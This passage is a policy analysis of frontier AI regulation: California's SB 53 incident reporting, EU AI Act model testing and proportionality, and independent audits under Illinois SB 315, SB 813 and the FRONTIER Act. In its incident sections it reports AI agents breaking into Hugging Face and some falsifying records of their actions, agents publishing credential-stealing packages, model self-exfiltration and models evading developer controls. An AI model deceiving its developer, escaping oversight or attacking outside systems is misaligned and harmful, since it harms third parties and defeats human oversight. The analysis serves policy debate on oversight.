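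Publishing a framework also opens a company's safety plans to criticism. If a company admits it has no plan for stolen weights, insurers, journalists and its own staff can ask why. SB 53 also requires companies to explain material changes, which makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. This scrutiny works only if those people care and can understand the document. Stronger safeguards may win a company some business customers from its rivals, but most of the people an epidemic would kill are not customers of the company that caused it.

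So far, legislators have continued to pursue requirements that go beyond disclosure. Wiener said in February 2026 that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois then adopted an audit requirement. AI Now's concern would be better founded if a disclosure law blocked stricter rules, for instance if a weak federal disclosure law displaced state laws.

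Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and found that it met them only partially or vaguely. The score is a limited test of proportionality, because a law that satisfied every principle might impose burdens far greater than its benefits.

### What happened in SB 53's first year

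Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond legal requirements. Because the two are separate, SB 53's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks presumably applies only to the compliance document. If other developers do the same, the law could end up enforcing companies' more modest promises but not their most ambitious ones.

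The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI treated the coding model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the safeguards were meant to protect against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI said it had complied, arguing that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

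Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to hold OpenAI to. But OpenAI had written the framework itself, and it used the ambiguous wording as a defence. A court could settle what the framework meant if the attorney general brought a case, although no enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public. A company that expects to be sued over its framework also has a reason to make the next version vaguer.

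The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different problem. As the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that most warning signs fall outside it. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer counts even if no one is injured, but only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

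Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, but some of the agents falsified records of their actions, which arguably amounted to deceiving their developer. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Experts disagree about such judgments, and a company has an incentive to make them in its own favour. Outsiders also can't confirm that the internal model mainly responsible for the breach was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it wasn't, SB 53's reporting duty would not have applied to it.

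SB 53's definition of a reportable incident works badly even in the simpler case of stolen model weights. A report is most useful while investigators can still trace the copy, but the developer usually has no duty to tell the state about the theft until somebody has been hurt. The reporting duty therefore does poorly on the suitability step of the EU proportionality test.

Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047 in favour of a narrower law. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That might have covered the break-in, but OpenAI would still have had to judge the risk of future harm. The clearer fix is to require developers to report specified events, whether or not they suggest a risk of catastrophe.

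In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had declined to endorse in 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that evade internal controls. These duties could make a break-in less likely or easier to detect, but the monitoring duty would not itself require developers to report what they find.

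The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported to California. The California Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual report on them on 1 January 2027, according to its official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will contain only anonymised, combined information. A low number of reports could mean that few serious incidents happened, or that few of them met the definition.

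### Why the EU's duty may miss incidents during testing

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. But the Institute for Law & AI argues that the report was partly due to luck, so Europe may not have solved California's problem.

The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, the finished products built around a model. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, but "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any.

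The Commission has tried to fill this gap. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and so does the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI signed. The guidelines give as examples cyberattacks and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The definition can therefore cover a model that carries out an attack as well as one that is attacked. However, neither document binds the courts, and a company could insist on the Act's narrower wording.

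It is also less clear whether the reporting duty covers incidents during testing, because the Act generally applies to models on the EU market. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Institute thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural trigger for the duty, and that the report then had to cover every model that played a significant part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the incident.

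In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

The table compares the two regimes with the amendments the Institute recommends for California. The comparison applies to covered developers whose models exceed the compute threshold.

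| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | SB 53 with the proposed amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the secret weights of a model on sale in the EU; nobody is hurt | No report | Report | Report |
| Agents built only on an unreleased model break into another company during a test; nobody is hurt | Usually no report | Uncertain | Report |
| A model evades its developer's controls but reaches no outside system | Report only if it deceived the developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Uncertain | Report |
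| A developer loses control of a model on sale in the EU, and one person dies | Report | Report | Report |

### How much more should developers report?

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers losses of control like the one at Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report observable events, such as theft of weights or an autonomous cyberattack, even if no one was hurt. This standard is easier to defend than the present test, because an engineer can usually tell whether an agent entered someone else's server but cannot measure how much the intrusion raised the risk of catastrophe.

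The Institute would also extend the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations and those still in training. The extra burden is small if few incidents occur. A company could still avoid reports by not looking for incidents, so the Institute would require companies to maintain reasonable detection procedures. SB 53's quarterly summaries currently have the same flaw, because they cover only the assessments that a developer chooses to carry out.

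Other parts of the proposal would burden developers more. Cal OES could compel records and testimony, and examine a developer's systems with the help of outside experts. Large developers would write quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk and update the state within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially. Light-touch advocates who worry about official discretion have good reason to ask for limits on Cal OES's powers, such as a rule that it may open an investigation only after a reportable event.

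Near misses are the hardest incidents to include without creating too much work. They can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone, but there may be very many of them. If 10,000 of the tens of thousands of incidents that MacCarthy and Beier mention needed a report, and each report took 20 hours, developers would spend 200,000 hours on them, or roughly a year's work for 100 people, and Cal OES would still have to read the reports. At the same 20 hours each, reporting fifty break-ins at outside companies would take 1,000 hours. California could require an immediate report for each break-in or theft of weights, and let developers summarise near misses every quarter.

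The incident reports the state already receives would also be more useful if it could share them more widely. Cal OES may pass a report to the federal government but not to another developer whose systems have the same flaw. A confidential alert would warn that developer without publicly exposing the company that had the incident, so it is less restrictive than publication.

The Institute suggests clearer guidelines for Europe and possibly a safe harbour, which would protect a company from sanctions if it reported an incident. Aviation regulators offer similar protection for some mistakes. Companies would have less reason to hide their failures, but a careless company might escape a fine by reporting the incident promptly. The US aviation scheme limits that problem by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. An AI version could protect a developer that reported a near miss,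 but leave it open to penalties if it had knowingly switched off safeguards.

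## How much testing may a regulator demand?

A disclosure law such as SB 53 lets developers decide how thoroughly to check their own models for dangers. A law that requires testing limits that choice, so someone must decide how much testing is enough. In the European Union, the law partly determines the answer, because the principle of proportionality binds regulators as well as legislators. If the European Commission demands a test that reveals nothing, or one that a cheaper test could replace, the developer can challenge the demand in court.

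### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies that put general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market must evaluate each model, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Article 55 does not specify how many tests a company must run or how realistic they must be.

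The Code of Practice goes into more detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Two chapters cover transparency and copyright, and the third, on safety and security, is for models with systemic risk. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

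The Code requires evaluations to target a specific risk, described in a scenario, and to match the way people are expected to use the model. A company may also have to do more extensive evaluations, depending on the results of lighter ones. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, went further and said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 does not specify who must carry out the evaluation, so a company that has not signed the Code might dispute her reading.

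### The Commission's powers and their use so far

Developers have had to obey these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum is €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

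According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can begin by requesting information, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. In September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

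So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some of the most advanced developers also had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

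On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

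Any such case may depend on whether the Act covers testing, a question that also affects incident reports. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers quoted in the press say the Act's exemption for research puts testing outside its scope. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could still ask whether a developer had properly evaluated a model that it sells in the EU, but it would have much less power over a dangerous model that the developer uses only internally.

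### When is an evaluation proportionate?

In a February 2026 paper in Science, Mougan and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to decide how much testing the law justifies. The paper grew out of AI Office workshops. They apply the three steps of the EU test to individual evaluations, and treat the information an evaluation provides about a risk as its benefit.

An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. They suggest four criteria:

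- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human error.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance. A test that every model passes, or that none can pass, reveals very little.
- Specific: it measures something that matters to the risk in question. A general programming exam says less about cyberattacks than a test of finding security flaws.
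- Rigorous: it follows the science of measurement, so that the results are valid and reliable.

A test can satisfy each of these partly or fully, so a regulator has to decide case by case how much is enough. The decision also depends on the model's setting, because a model that can run programs on a network needs a different test from the same model in a chat window.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with a lower burden. The burden includes money, computing time, staff and intrusion, such as when testers need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt its deployment.

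Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram that plots burden against effectiveness. Each testing method is a curve, and each point on the curve is one possible evaluation, because testers can run the same method with more tasks or better tools. Evaluations below a minimum level of effectiveness are unsuitable. Among the rest, the necessary ones lie on the Pareto frontier, where a regulator can get more information only by imposing a larger burden.

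The table illustrates this with invented figures. Information is scored from 0 to 100, and the assumed minimum for a suitable evaluation is 30.

| Invented evaluation | Burden | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | €10,000 | 20 | Unsuitable |
| Short practical screen | €50,000 | 45 | On the frontier |
| Badly designed simulation | €400,000 | 45 | Unnecessary, because the screen is as informative |
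| Realistic test with 50 tasks | €500,000 | 75 | On the frontier |
| Realistic test with 500 tasks | €3 million | 85 | On the frontier |

The necessity step rules out only the badly designed simulation. Three evaluations remain, and the most expensive costs sixty times as much as the cheapest. A developer can't use the €500,000 test to show that a €3 million one is unnecessary, because the cheaper test is less informative. Most of the dispute about how much testing is too much therefore has to be settled at the last step, balance.

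In the balance step, the regulator asks whether the information is worth the burden. Moving from the screen to the 50-task test costs €15,000 for each extra point of information, while moving from 50 tasks to 500 costs €250,000 per point. The 500-task test may still be worthwhile if the model could help cause a disaster and the regulator is unsure how likely that is. Mougan and colleagues would let the answer change as evidence about the model accumulates. Before anyone has tested the model, a regulator could rely on early signs such as its training data or expected number of users.

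They also measure burden relative to the company's size and capacity, and consider whether the company itself caused the difficulty. A developer that schedules a release three days after training ends would have a weak case for calling a two-week test too slow.

Their account of burden leaves out the danger to outsiders. They wrote before the Hugging Face break-in, in which a test harmed another company. A more realistic test may give a model better tools and more time, which also makes an escape more harmful. A regulator that demands such a test should treat the cost of containing the model, and the damage if containment fails, as part of the burden.

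### The cybersecurity example

Mougan and colleagues apply their method to one scenario, in which a criminal uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests in which a model works through tasks in a controlled environment.

| Test | What it measures | Burden | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Whether a model can find and exploit flaws that researchers planted, with strong hints about where they are | Low; the test is self-contained | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger |
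| BountyBench | Performance on a wider range of tasks, in conditions closer to those of security experts | Higher; testers must set up several systems | Shows gradual progress and different kinds of failure |
| CyberGym | Ability to find and exploit flaws from start to finish, across a larger and more varied set | Apparently the highest | Gives the most reliable measurement |

They conclude that each test has versions on the frontier, so all three can be necessary. A regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval. If a model clearly fails despite the hints, it is unlikely to succeed against real software, and testing can stop. If the model does well or the result is unclear, the regulator could require BountyBench, or even CyberGym, to become confident enough about the risk.

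Starting with a screen saves money only if it rules out enough models. At the invented costs above, running the 50-task test on twenty models would cost €10 million. Screening all twenty would cost €1 million, and if fifteen clearly failed, testing the other five would add €2.5 million, for a total of €3.5 million. If none failed, the total would be €11 million, more than skipping the screen. At these prices, the screen saves money only if it rules out more than one model in ten.

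The strongest new models will probably pass an easy screening test, so a regulator might as well begin their evaluation with a harder one. The screening test is more useful for weaker models that exceed the AI Act's compute threshold. It also has to be reliable. A dangerous model may fail it only because testers gave the model poor instructions or tools, and would then escape closer examination.

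The example is narrow. Mougan and colleagues offer it only as an illustration and say that the three tests leave out other kinds of cyberattack. The tests would probably also miss dangers that arise only when many agents work together.

### What the method leaves unsolved

Nobody can yet draw the diagram with real numbers. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed minimum for how much information a suitable evaluation must provide, and no established way to decide when two evaluations are equally effective. One test may be more realistic and another more rigorous, with no common unit for comparing them. Their ranking of the three cyber tests is a reasoned judgment without published scores or costs.

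Better measurements would help, but Mougan and colleagues accept that the final choice would still be a value judgment. Two people could agree that a test costs €3 million and halves the uncertainty about a risk, and still disagree about whether to require it. Since EU courts leave complex technical assessments largely to the regulator, the AI Office will usually decide.

Some of the paper's authors may gain from the discretion it describes. Nine of the 22 list an affiliation with the AI Office, and two more work at the Commission's research centre. Others come from organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Irregular, and Dan Lahav of Irregular declares an equity interest in the company. Another author, Vasilios Mavroudis, helped create HonestCyberEval. These ties are a reason for developers and independent researchers to check the paper's estimates of burden. They don't show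 that its method is wrong, and the paper does argue against unnecessary tests.

### Does the AI Act match duties to risk?

The law professor Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the AI Act do not follow it. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but for general-purpose models it defines systemic risk through broad effects on the EU market or society, which nobody can measure in the same way. Ebers thinks this gives developers too little guidance about what they must look for.

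The scenarios in the Code and in the Science paper partly answer him, because a developer can test whether a model helps a criminal find software flaws even if it can't test for "systemic risk" as a whole. The scenarios don't address his objection to the Act's compute threshold. He makes the common complaint that smaller models can be just as risky, and he also argues that the threshold's level was a political choice. He writes that France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

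Ebers also objects that the Act considers the risks of AI without weighing them against its benefits. EU law on medical devices, by contrast, accepts some risks if the benefits outweigh them. The Science paper has a similar problem. It weighs what a test reveals against the burden of testing, and mentions disruption to users, but does not explicitly count what society loses if a useful model arrives late. This omission hardly matters for a test that takes a few days, but it could matter a great deal for one that delays a release by months.

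His other criticisms concern the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act identifies most of these systems from a fixed list of uses, and Ebers complains that its drafters gave little evidence for their choices. A tool that only finds duplicates in a dataset can fall under a listed use, and its provider must then show that it qualifies for an exemption.

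In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann takes a more favourable view of the Act as a combination of precaution and proportionality, since it bans a few uses, regulates others strictly and leaves most AI alone. Both views can be right, because the Act's categories can match burden to risk in general and still misjudge particular systems. Ebers thinks that the Commission can repair much of the Act without new legislation, for example by changing the compute threshold and issuing guidelines.

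### Too burdensome or too lenient?

Companies object to the content and timing of the rules. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. That month more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to delay key parts of the Act for two years. Model evaluation is only one of several duties. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* also mentions cybersecurity, incident reports and disclosure of energy use.

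The stronger complaint about testing is that developers cannot easily predict which evaluations the AI Office will consider sufficient. The complaint about cost is hard to assess without figures. Developers know how much computing time and staff their evaluations require, and could strengthen their case by publishing the amounts. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers who design evaluations to do the same.

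Other critics think the EU relies too much on developers' word. In a November 2026 open letter, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell said that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They also want the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They ask it to enforce the Code in full, so their complaint is more about weak enforcement than about the Code's wording.

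Virkkunen shares part of their concern. She sees a clear danger that competition will lead some companies to release products without enough testing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company under that pressure also has a reason to choose an easy test or describe its results too favorably.

Regulators need staff to check test results. In July 2026, the EU announced a new enforcement team of 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the AI Office can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one, developers may spend millions on tests that do little to reduce the risk.

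The Commission could check developers' claims without repeating every test. It already has the power to evaluate models itself, so it could choose a few of a developer's reported results at random and try to reproduce them. The developer wouldn't know in advance which results the Commission would choose, so it would have a reason to report all of them accurately.

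## Should independent auditors check the developers?

An outside auditor can check whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework, and whether that framework is good enough. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing every new model, before release, for the ability to help people make biological weapons. An auditor checking compliance would look for records of the tests and compare their dates with the release date. An auditor checking adequacy would have to decide whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous model, and whether the company's safeguards would have been enough.

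Most of the dispute is about whether auditors should judge the adequacy of a developer's safety measures as well as its compliance. Compliance is mostly a question of fact, and some of the largest developers have accepted laws that require checks on it. Adequacy depends on how much risk is acceptable, and an auditor's judgment of it may influence what a company builds.

### Checking whether developers keep their promises

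Illinois is the first state to require audits. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and sign the report. State officials can read the report, but the public gets only a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the legislative analysis *SB 813* (2026) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

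The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes a similar yearly audit for large developers. It is narrower, because the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework, but the company must publish a redacted copy of the report as well as a summary. The main weakness of auditing companies against their own rules is that they can pass by promising almost nothing. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would prevent this if they were demanding.

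The dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex shows what a compliance audit could add. An auditor with access to internal records could have established which safeguards were running at release and how staff had understood the disputed wording before anyone complained. But the audit would not have clarified the wording, and yearly audits give a company another reason to promise less. An auditor can report that a commitment is too vague to check, though a poor one will just approve it.

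If such an audit cost $3 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.6% of its revenue on it, and the largest developers would spend a far smaller share. Relying on whistleblowers would be cheaper but probably less effective, since employees may not know about a broken promise or may be afraid to report it. Compliance audits therefore seem fairly easy to justify for large developers.

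The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so dismissing the auditor would break a company's promise but would not be illegal. Still, the six companies whose leaders signed it will find it harder to argue that an outside audit is an intolerable burden.

### Judging whether the precautions are good enough

Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), which the Under Secretary would license. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill gives the IVO the job of assessing whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The assessment covers models that the company uses only internally. It works as follows:

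1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to have the findings softened first.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

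If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report that too. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

An IVO could not stop a release. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but it sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the government within 72 hours.

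California has been more cautious. Early versions of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and let developers use the certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. A later version reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut, and legislators then dropped that too, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in court, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

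Legislators removed audit requirements from at least four earlier California bills, including SB 53. Business groups opposed to AB 1405 gave a plausible reason when they called today's AI auditing "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors' conduct. California is now trying to build an auditing profession before deciding whether to require audits. Few companies may pay for a voluntary assessment, especially now that it no longer gives them a legal defence.

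In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a single body for the whole industry, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first voluntarily share their models with the new body for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

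| Design | Who must take part | What the outsider judges | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers | Compliance with the law, including the company's own framework | No |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Large and very large developers | Compliance with the company's own framework | No |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | Very large developers | Adequacy of precautions | No, but it must refer an imminent risk to government |
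| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Risks posed by a model or system | No |
| Hassabis's body | Nobody at first, later all frontier developers in the US market | Results of safety tests | Yes, once the tests are compulsory |

### Can an auditor weigh a model's benefits against a catastrophe?

The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable precautions as those adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This writes a balancing test into law. It also answers a complaint that Ebers makes about the EU's AI Act, which considers risks without weighing them against benefits. In its simplest form, a model passes if

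B > p × L

where *B* is the expected yearly benefit, *p* the yearly probability of a catastrophe once the safeguards are in place, and *L* the loss it would cause.

A hypothetical model that brings benefits of $20 billion a year but could cause a $1 trillion loss would pass if the yearly probability of that loss were below 2%. If one expert puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 5%, the expected yearly loss is either $1 billion or $50 billion, and whether the model passes depends on which expert the IVO believes. Current tests can show that a model finds software flaws, but nobody has a reliable way to turn that result into a yearly probability of disaster.

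The benefits are almost as hard to estimate, because they depend on what millions of people do with the model. If a rival already sells a similar model, most of the benefits would exist anyway. The bill does not specify whether an IVO should count all the benefits or only those the new model adds.

Even with good estimates, the standard, read literally, would allow more useful models to pose more avoidable risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. Now suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk, cutting the expected loss by $5 billion a year. The standard would not require that safeguard, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it.

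An auditor would do better to ask whether a further precaution would cost less than the harm it prevents. In this example, the safeguard is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. The auditor still has to guess whether it does, but doesn't have to value the whole model.

In practice, IVOs would probably apply whatever methods the government had approved. Each applicant must propose its own benchmarks and metrics, and the Under Secretary may license it only after finding every element of its plan adequate to ensure acceptable risk. An Under Secretary who took that standard literally might license nobody, since no one can yet show that a set of tests ensures acceptable risk. One who applied it more loosely would license several firms, but their licences would then be little evidence that their methods work.

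Anthropic proposed a more modest review in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and question the company. The evaluator would then publish a review of the report's rigour, say whether the redactions were appropriate, and state any disagreement with the company's estimate of the risk. Evaluators could do this with present methods, because they would have to give reasons rather than certify that a model's benefits exceed its danger. This is probably the more defensible form of adequacy review for the next few years.

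### Private expertise or private licensing?

Some light-touch advocates prefer private verifiers to a government inspectorate, partly because private bodies can hire better people. Thomas (2026) estimates in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Competing verifiers could also try different methods, whereas a statute might fix one method that soon became obsolete. A company that distrusts officials may also prefer to answer to professionals. Dean Ball proposed private auditors soon after the Trump administration restricted models under requirements that nobody knew.

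David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, has generally opposed anything that looks like licensing. But according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, he saw merit in Hassabis's idea and thought it better than direct government regulation. In its final form, Hassabis's scheme would still be a licensing system, because a developer could not release a frontier model in the United States until the body had passed it. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts his plan with that of Dario Amodei, who also wants a body that can block releases, but wants it to be a federal agency with that power from the first day.

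The FRONTIER Act is further from licensing, because a developer may release a model over its IVO's objections. But an unfavourable report could alarm customers and insurers, so a company might treat the IVO's recommendations as orders. The company would then have fewer protections than it has against an agency, which usually has to invite comments on its rules and defend them in court. The California Chamber of Commerce raised this concern about an earlier version of SB 813, warning of "quasi-regulatory standards" made outside the normal safeguards. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer reply to its IVO but not appeal a finding. A right to a second opinion from another IVO would partly fix that.

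Private verification doesn't remove official discretion either. The Under Secretary would license IVOs and could revoke their licences, so an administration hostile to a developer might pressure its IVO. A FINRA-style body would have the same problem, because under constitutional law a private body's rules cannot bind companies without government approval. Thomas would limit political pressure by letting only the body's board remove board members. Independent members would outnumber those from industry, as they do at FINRA (12 to 10).

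### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The FRONTIER Act also forbids fees that depend on the result of a compliance audit, and California's criteria for IVOs include a similar ban. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still go easy on a client to keep its business. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so losing one client could matter a lot. An IVO with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

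The collapse of the energy company Enron is a well-known warning from financial auditing. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and creating a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

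The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

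The lesson applies best to compliance audits, where a second auditor can check the same records. It is harder to apply to audits of adequacy, because nobody can remeasure catastrophic risk with a better instrument. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is similar to the repeat measurements. Congress could add the other two features by letting the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers and pay them from a fund that developers finance. Anthropic has suggested pooled funding, and Thomas would finance his body through a charge on companies that supply computing power. Assigning IVOs would weaken the competition between them that light-touch advocates want, but some of that competition would be over who was most lenient.

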